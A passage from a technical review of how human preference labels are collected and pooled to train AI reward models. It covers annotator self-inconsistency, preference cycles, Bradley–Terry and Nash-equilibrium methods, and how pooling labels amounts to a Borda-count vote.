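Ghafouri and colleagues summarize later research. Jon Krosnick argued that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results. John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations about a political issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Such a person has good reasons to waver, and how often they give each answer is informative even if a single answer isn't.

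Wording influences what comes to mind. In an example associated with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. If annotators react this way, some of what a reward model seems to learn about a request will be about its phrasing.

These findings may apply only partly to preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than stating a position on an abstract policy, and that many annotators have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

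### Asking the same people about AI answers again

Few published datasets include planned repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one that does, from a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

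The margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 percentage points, and the 59% comes from only 29 comparisons. Participants could also say "about the same", so some of those who didn't repeat their choice may have moved to a tie rather than to the other answer. Still, exact recall is unlikely after three days, and a rate near 68% would mean that much of the disagreement in preference data exists within individuals. The researchers found the slight preferences so unreliable that they tested their reward model only on strong ones.

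Of the 821 judgments that passed the study's quality checks, 148 (18%) were "about the same", even though the researchers had selected pairs in which the two answers differed substantially. A form without an "about the same" option would have recorded all 148 as preferences.

The study can't provide a value for V, because participants judged answers to their own past questions and nobody else judged the same pairs. Both disagreement rates have to come from the same pairs, so a figure from elsewhere won't work. For example, the agreement rates discussed earlier show that different people disagree about 27% of the time on general instructions. Subtracting a self-disagreement rate of 32% from that would make V negative, which is impossible for a variance.

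### Looking for inconsistency in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar evidence in two public datasets that weren't designed to provide it. In the first, PRISM, participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100, and each person rated every request once (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026, *PluriHarms*).

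To find comparable items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, giving identical texts a score of 1. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
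| Typical (median) annotator's rate | 56% | 37% |

These rates count many reasonable differences as inconsistencies. The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one request to seem more harmful. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies went in the expected direction. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, annotators may have liked one answer better.

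The 56% for PRISM is harder to interpret. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, and the median probably comes from that larger pool. Participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so a pool of that size almost certainly contains different answers to the same prompt, which people are supposed to rate differently.

### Forty-four repeated answers

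The strictest test in the paper uses 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories. A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the annotator formed on the spot, so the neutral answer about West might seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. A measurement artifact is a rating that comes from confusion or carelessness, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. The last category is genuine views that haven't settled.

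| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure from this exercise is that 57% of the cases were non-attitudes. All 25 non-attitudes concern small talk or facts. Language models often greet people in exactly the same words, so a search for identical answers will find many greetings. None of the cases about opinions, ethics or politics were non-attitudes, so the exercise doesn't support the argument that preferences are missing where values are contested.

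The researchers also sorted exchanges partly by content. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about an exchange, and answered no for greetings. They stress that they didn't apply this test mechanically, but using it at all weakens their claim that the link between content and category supports the classification. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same ratings. Similarly, Saravanan and colleagues' theorem implies that repeating a choice isn't enough to distinguish wavering from having no view.

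The 44 cases don't show how often people score inconsistently either, because the search kept only identical answers whose scores were at least 15 points apart. Calculating that rate would also require knowing how often people gave identical answers similar scores.

These ratings also probably didn't all come from separate occasions. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model at once. Several of the published examples are replies to follow-up messages, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", so the two identical answers were probably on screen together. Giving them 90 and 59 would be odd, but it wouldn't show that an opinion had changed over time. A careless participant might have moved one slider and ignored the other.

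### The wording test

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs of requests differed only in wording. A person's two ratings of such a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred 5% of the time for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

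The reactor requests may not be equivalent. On average, people rated one 15 points more harmful than the other, and random wavering would have roughly cancelled out across 91 people. The difference may come from how PluriHarms was built. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from benign to unmistakably harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same request into the final set. Some of the closest pairs may therefore have been written to differ in harmfulness.

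Even with perfect paraphrases, the test cannot isolate the effect of wording. Someone who rates a request 80 today might rate the identical request 60 tomorrow, and PluriHarms did not measure this variation because nobody rated the same request twice. The 17% therefore combines wording effects with this variation and any real differences between the requests.

In the other four pairs, 8% of people rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of non-attitudes. But one researcher decided which request was milder, and some of those decisions are debatable. The researcher classed one request about self-injury as milder because its writer claimed to want to avoid the risks. An annotator who distrusted that claim could reasonably have rated the request higher.

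### Does filtering change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. To simulate a small labelling project, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They drew from all annotators, then from the more consistent half, then from the less consistent half.

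Using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.7%, or 28 requests, seems to add the results of these two different filters. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if half the annotators were removed at random. Some would, especially since Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of the requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a few points can change the majority verdict.

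The measure of inconsistency has a bigger problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random requests, and doesn't use repeated or paraphrased requests. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so someone who rates a mild privacy request 10 and a serious one 90 will tend to look less consistent than someone who rates every privacy request 80, although the first person may be paying closer attention.

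This could also explain why the consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as evidence that unstable annotators are too permissive. It might instead reflect people who condemn whole topics, which would make both their harm ratings and their consistency scores high. Ghafouri and colleagues also write in their abstract that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

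### Objections, and the cost of finding out

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections, including that annotators were merely inattentive. They reply that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks. That makes carelessness an incomplete explanation, though someone who passes a check can still skim a later item.

According to the paper, better noise models, such as those that estimate each annotator's reliability, would not solve the problem. A random click and a judgment that depends on context need different treatment, it argues, even if both look like noise. The identifiability theorem supports this, because no noise model can recover a distinction that the anonymous choices don't contain. Systematic inconsistencies, like systematic labelling errors, also don't average out over a large dataset.

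Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, although some expect them to matter less as developers turn to rewards that a program can check. They concede that nobody yet knows how common missing preferences are in the data companies use, or whether filtering annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model.

Estimating how much of a split vote is persistent disagreement needn't cost much. In the cheapest proposed design, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label and see 5% of them twice. The 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But each item has only one annotator, so the repeats measure how often people contradict themselves, not how often they contradict each other. Having a second person label the same 500 items would cost another $250 and make it possible to estimate persistent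 disagreement. An abstain button would require no extra labels.

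## Inconsistent preferences and answers that change with the question

When people compare three or more answers in pairs, they may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. This pattern is called a cycle. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so no set of scores can either. A cycle can arise because one person's choices form a cycle, or because people who are each consistent disagree in a way that makes their combined votes form one.

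### One person's choices

An annotator might pick the more readable of two answers unless it has at least two more errors than the other. Answer A is the most readable and has two errors, B is less readable and has one, and C is the least readable and has none. The annotator picks A over B and B over C, because the more readable answer has only one extra error in each pair, but picks C over A, because A has two more errors.

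*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) described rules of this kind and tested whether people use them. Harvard students chose between two gambles at a time from a set of five, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). Cards showed the payoff as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, so the chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some students to choose the higher payoff when the two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

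Eight of 18 students showed this pattern in a first session and then judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of them violated even weak stochastic transitivity, five by a statistically significant margin. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky had picked both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, so the experiment shows that cycles can happen but doesn't measure how common they are.

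### Consistent people, circular votes

Now suppose three annotators each have a fixed ranking.

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three annotators can each rank A, B and C consistently while their combined votes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Asking the annotators again would reveal no inconsistency in any one person's answers.

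If each person ranks three answers consistently, a majority can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but the three win rates can't all exceed two-thirds. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so the win rates can't add up to more than 200%. If each is 70%, they add up to 210%. Then either at least a tenth of the people made circular choices themselves, deliberately or by mistake, or different people judged different pairs.

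### A cycle in a Bradley–Terry fit

Take that 70% cycle, with equally many labels for each pair. Every answer wins half its comparisons overall, so, as with the circular edits described earlier, all three scores come out equal and every predicted win rate is 50%. The loss is ln 2, or 0.693 per label, whereas the true probabilities would give

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611

Collecting more labels won't remove the gap. The scores and the loss are the same as if the annotators had tossed coins, so an engineer can't tell from them that a pattern has been lost. The pattern is visible in the raw win rates, which multiply to 0.343 in one direction round the cycle and 0.027 in the other. But this check needs several labels on each of the three pairs, and most answers in preference data appear in only one comparison.

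The model can rank the options in the cycle if some pairs have more labels than others. If A against B gets ten times as many labels as each of the other pairs, the scores become 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B. The model then predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, although C beats A 70% of the time.

### Models that can represent a cycle

A pairwise preference model is a network that reads two answers together and returns the probability that the first is preferred. It doesn't score answers individually, so it can predict that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It also takes more computation, since ranking 64 answers requires 2,016 comparisons, one for each pair, while a reward model needs only 64 scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that such networks give different results depending on which answer comes first, even after training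 on shuffled pairs.

Their alternative gives each answer a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers, a and b, the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are

a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two predicted win rates always add up to 100%. If b is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

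Three points spaced a third of a turn apart on a circle can represent the 70% cycle: A at (0.99, 0), B at (−0.49, 0.86) and C at (−0.49, −0.86). The log-odds of A over B are 0.99 × 0.86, or 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% win rate. The log-odds of B over C and C over A are the same. Each answer beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it. Longer lists of numbers allow more complicated patterns.

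Zhang and colleagues built four artificial cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback. Their model predicted every choice correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model was right on 50% to 63% of them. A ranking of three answers can get at most two of a cycle's three pairs right, so 63% is close to the limit for any model that gives each answer a single score.

The benefits on ordinary data are less clear. On RewardBench, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small Gemma model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger Llama. RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Ordinary scores can represent that, so these gains aren't evidence of cycles. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with the new model and with Bradley–Terry, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. Policies trained with the new model had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons,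 but they also wrote longer answers. After an adjustment for length, the Bradley–Terry policies had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the circular form can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is better than A, B and C. With two numbers per answer, D can beat only answers less than half a turn ahead of it. The cycle goes all the way round, so D must lose to or tie with at least one of the three. Using more numbers per answer lets D beat all three, but for any fixed number, there is still some cycle for which no answer can beat every member.

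Their remedy is to add an ordinary score to the circular part. Any table of log-odds splits into a ranking and a remainder that only circles. The earlier table of three answers, in which A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 80% and A beat C 67%, shows how:

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
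| A over C | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.69 |

An answer's score in the ranking part is its average log-odds against all three answers, with the comparison against itself counted as 0. This gives 0.69, 0 and −0.69, the same scores as in the Bradley–Terry model. The remainder is a cycle in which each answer beats the next 67% of the time. If D's score is high enough, it can beat every member of a cycle without changing the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, the combined model gained 1.23 percentage points with the small Gemma model.

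### Nash learning from human feedback

A model that can represent cycles has no highest-scoring answer for a policy to aim at. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore train the policy to be one that no other policy beats on average. In symbols, they look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P is the probability that people prefer an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. A rival can always copy π and win half the time, so the best possible guarantee is 50%. A policy that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium, the game-theory term for a strategy that an opponent can't exploit.

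For the 70% cycle, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities that the policy gives each answer. A rival that always gives A wins 70% of the time when the policy gives B and 30% of the time when it gives C, so it wins more than half the time overall if p_B exceeds p_C. In the same way, a rival that always gives B does so if p_C exceeds p_A, and one that always gives C does so if p_A exceeds p_B. Ruling out all three requires equal probabilities, so the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

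If the three scores were equal, RLHF would not change the starting model's probabilities. If those were 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, a rival that always gave C would beat the model 56% of the time.

Munos and colleagues think the Nash policy reflects a divided population better. They describe three almost equally large groups whose combined preferences among three answers form a cycle. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF gives only one answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch it to another. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and the same change shifts it only slightly. The contrast is weaker with the usual penalty, because tiny differences in score then barely change the RLHF policy.

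The probabilities in a Nash policy don't measure how popular each answer is, though. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A wins 65% of its comparisons on average and C wins 45%, but the Nash policy gives A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%. Because A beats B so heavily, the policy has to give C four times as often as B to stop a rival that always gives A from winning more than half the time. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if one answer beats every other, even by 51 to 49, the Nash policy gives only that answer, and so never gives the answers a minority prefers.

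In practice, the policy writes one answer, and a blend of the current policy and the starting model writes another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first answer wins, and Munos and colleagues keep the usual penalty. In their test on summaries, with a large language model as judge, the best version beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time. A version trained only against the starting model beat the same policy 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't consider the comparison with RLHF fair, because the two methods used differently trained models of preference.

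### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that cycles are almost inevitable. They first simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% produced a cycle. Then they proved that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle among n answers is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches certainty as n grows. The proof assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking, drawn independently of the others' rankings. In one version, all rankings are equally likely. In the other, they follow Luce's formula, with weights that stay within fixed limits however many answers there are.

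This result is partly due to the number of possible sets. A hundred answers contain 161,700 sets of three. If three annotators each rank the answers at random, their majority votes on any given set have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At least one cycle is therefore almost certain.

Despite the word "impossibility", the Luce version also doesn't show that the population's preferences are cyclic. If rankings follow Luce's formula, then across the whole population every pair follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and one set of scores fits everybody's combined preferences. The cycles appear in the votes of a small panel, and with enough annotators they disappear wherever the weights differ. The theorem is still a good reason to distrust the majority votes of three people about hundreds of answers.

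Most counts of circular preferences in real choices come from lotteries, and psychologists have disputed them for decades. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that there was no clear evidence of circular preferences in individuals. A person who switches between several consistent rankings can still make circular choices overall, just as voters with consistent rankings can produce circular majorities.

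*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate real preference cycles from noise. People decide faster when their preference is clear, so a cycle consisting only of fast decisions is hard to attribute to noise.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles per person | 95 | 306 |
| Violated transitivity | 21% | 15% |
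| Violated it with fast decisions only | 11% | 14% |

A stricter version of the test still found many cycles that, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, no model of consistent preferences plus noise can explain. In a typical cycle, people accepted a series of small cuts in payoff for slightly better chances, then undid them all by accepting a much worse chance of a much larger payoff.

Cycles can even be the most common pattern when the lotteries are specially designed, as Butler and Pogrebna (2018) found in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. Three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes, are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose the first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. The first has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery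 that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

These rates can't be applied to chatbot answers, which differ in many more ways than chance and payoff. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how its developers cleaned a large preference dataset, lists three situations where cycles typically occur: near ties between answers that differ only in style, subjective tasks, and groups of annotators who disagree. The developers correct or give less weight to labels that create a cycle contradicting a trusted reward model. This makes sense for near ties, but it could erase real disagreement between groups.

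*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from language models' judgments improved rankings and training, and takes this as a sign that most of the cycles were noise. The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing contradictory labels will help a method that needs a consistent order whether or not the contradictions were noise.

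Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think that noise explains only part of the inconsistency. They repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, varying the order and wording. One model preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Across nearly all models and tasks, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise around one ranking would allow. Strong transitivity can also fail without a cycle when answers share much of their text.

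A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues see this as a sign that models hold plural preferences. But modelling Qwen 2.5's choices about half-lives took the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings, and half-lives have correct values, so some of the rankings must reflect different mistakes. Modelling human judgments on the moral dilemmas took about 2.6.

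### What flexibility costs

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) argues against choosing a model that can represent cycles just because cycles might exist. It considers K answers with n labels for every pair, and true win rates that depend only on differences in score. A reward model can use all of an answer's comparisons to estimate its score, while a fully flexible model has to learn each pair from that pair's own n labels. The guaranteed limit on the flexible model's worst error is larger by a factor that grows like √K. The worst error matters because a policy in training will tend to find the pairs where the model is most wrong.

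With 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, their formulas limit the worst error as follows.

| Answers | Reward model | Fully flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 20 | 8 points | 21 points |

These are upper limits rather than typical errors, and the example favours the reward model by assuming that scores are correct. In the 70% cycle, Bradley–Terry is wrong by 20 percentage points on every pair however many labels there are, and 60 labels per pair are enough to guarantee that a flexible model does better. Real preference data rarely have that many labels for one pair. But flexible models in practice share weights across all texts, so their disadvantage should be smaller than in the example, where each pair is learned separately. A developer who suspects cycles would do well to collect repeated labels on all three pairs in a few sets of three texts before giving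 up scores.

### Choosing, rating and adding options

People can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, now called preference reversal. Many people choose a nearly certain $4 over a one in three chance of $16, but the same people often put a higher price on the risky bet when asked what each is worth to them. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the many experiments that followed and gives two possible explanations, that people's preferences may be circular or that the way of asking may change them.

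Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the risky one but values the safe bet at $3.80 and the risky one at $5. If the prices are sincere, this person's preferences form a cycle, because they prefer the safe bet to the risky one, find the risky one as good as $5, prefer $5 to $3.80, and find $3.80 as good as the safe bet. If people weigh different considerations when pricing than when choosing, their answers need not form a cycle within either format, but the two formats don't measure a single preference.

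UltraFeedback's pairs come from ratings of single answers, while other preference datasets record direct choices. If annotators reverse their preferences as gamblers do, the same two answers could get opposite labels in the two kinds of dataset, and a reward model trained on both would average the conflicting labels. Having the same people rate and compare the same answers would show how often these reversals happen.

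Adding an option can also change a choice between the original ones. This happens when near-copies split votes, which Luce's axiom fails to predict, and, for a different reason, when a person's choices form a cycle. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A must still pick one when shown all three. Whichever they pick, they would choose one of the others over it in a direct comparison. If they pick A, for example, removing B leaves A against C, and they pick C. Butler and Pogrebna found systematic shifts of this general kind when they added or removed lotteries. A form that asks for a favourite or a full ranking hides an individual's cycle because it leaves no way to record one.

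The order in which answers appear can by itself create a cycle. Suppose annotators have no preference among A, B and C but pick the answer on the left 70% of the time. If the software always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A, the labels form the same 70% cycle as above. Randomizing the positions brings all three win rates to 50%. Recording the position with each label lets an analyst check for the bias.

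## Pooling many people into one score

A reward model gives each answer a single score, however many people supplied the labels. Even if each person chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, with their own fixed utilities, their pooled labels will generally violate the formula. Fitting scores to those labels then resolves the disagreements among them by a voting rule, though the engineers may not have intended to use one.

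### Why a mixture breaks the formula

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of groups that each follow Bradley–Terry but have different preferences. Suppose half of a population follows Bradley–Terry and chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The model then implies that they choose A over C 98.8% of the time. The other half splits evenly on every pair. In the pooled labels, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 74.4% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to match both 70% figures would predict 84.5% for A over C. The two figures for A over C differ because pooling averages the groups' probabilities, while Bradley–Terry adds log-odds.

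A reward model that can tell more answers apart may fit the preference data worse. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the avoidable loss into two parts, one from treating different answers as the same and one from disagreements that no scores can fit. Their example has three answers in a cycle, each beating the next two-thirds of the time. A network with too few features can't tell two of the answers apart, so it predicts 50% for a pair that splits 67 to 33. A network with more features can distinguish all three, but no scores can fit the cycle. On public data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

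### The Borda count theorem

An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average probability of beating the answers it is compared with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators compare pairs drawn uniformly at random, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

The proof starts from the rule that at the best fit, each answer's expected wins equal its observed wins. If a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win, this means that

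Borda count of A = average of σ(s_A − s_z) over all answers z

Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − s_z) over all answers z. Each term rises with t, so f does too. An answer's Borda count is f evaluated at its score, so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher score.

The argument holds even if the choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of observed and expected wins to Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, but these early versions assumed the model was correct. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit scores follow the same order.

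The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. It also relies on uniform sampling, because an answer's average depends on which answers it is compared with. When all the scores depend on the same network weights, the fitted model can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when each score is a weighted sum of features. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others better can mean getting a unanimous pair wrong.

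Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win. The scores then rank answers by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes, most obviously, the annotator's identity, but also the instructions the annotator was following, the day of the week, and the random noise in Thurstone's model. The reward model has to average over all hidden context, and according to the theorem it does so by Borda count.

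They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but an answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't. Training would teach the chatbot to leave the grant out.

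Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the pairs isn't given the criterion, but it could infer it from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the helpfulness prompts mostly weren't. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm.

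| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The scores from the model trained on both kinds of label were a compromise between the two, and it scored the harmful answer higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. The experiment shows that a hidden criterion can have this effect, but it probably overstates the problem in the published dataset, where the prompts reveal the criterion. The researchers also tested only the scores, not a chatbot trained on them.

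### One summary length for three groups

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the pooled scores favour an answer that hardly anyone is keen on. Three equally large groups have these utilities for summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

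The medium summary has the lowest average utility. But if members of each group choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, it beats the short summary 73% of the time in groups 1 and 3, where it leads by 1 point, and 5% of the time in group 2, where it trails by 3, for an average of 50.3%. It also wins 50.3% of the time on average against the long summary, while short and long each beat the other half the time. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count and the highest score.

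Medium summaries lead by a fitted gap of only 0.013, so a policy that started with all three lengths equally likely would, with τ = 1, produce them 33.6% of the time. Maximizing average utility with the same penalty would have reduced that to 26%. The effect is much larger if people always choose the summary they like better, even if they prefer it only slightly, and choose at random when they have no preference. Medium then beats each of the others 67% of the time, the gap grows to 0.69, and the policy produces medium summaries half the time. Noise in people's choices makes this effect smaller because weak preferences then produce narrower wins than strong ones.

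Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the share of each group that picked each of the four answers. Borda count ranked the second-least-likely answer first, though it was only the second or third choice of every group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Both results depend on utilities inferred with a choice formula, and respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing one answer for everybody.

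### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

No method can recover average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers, A and B, and two imaginary populations in which everyone values A at 0 and always picks the answer they prefer. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both votes split 50–50. An algorithm given only the votes must rank A and B the same way for both populations, so it will be wrong about at least one of them even with unlimited data.

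Noisy choices carry some information about the strength of people's preferences, but not enough to determine which option has the higher average utility. Suppose 20% of people prefer A by a gap of 4 and 80% prefer B by a gap of 0.49. Under Bradley–Terry, the vote is 50–50, the same as if everyone were indifferent, yet A's average utility is 0.41 higher. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A person with a gap of 4 already chooses A 98% of the time, so doubling the gap adds less than 2 percentage points. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every continuous choice model with at least two groups.

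Borda count and average utility agree if people's departures from the average are random, independent across answers and distributed in the same way for each answer. The fitted scores then rank answers by average utility. Two equally controversial poems might come close to meeting these conditions. The summaries don't, because people disagree sharply about long and short ones and hardly at all about medium ones.

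Even when the majority in every pair favours the answer with higher average utility, the answer with the highest average utility can miss the top score. Suppose 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90% of people, including all of A's supporters, and 1 to the rest. C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility and beats both B and C 60–40. But B beats C 90–10, so B's average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A, and B gets the highest score.

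### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a ratio called distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

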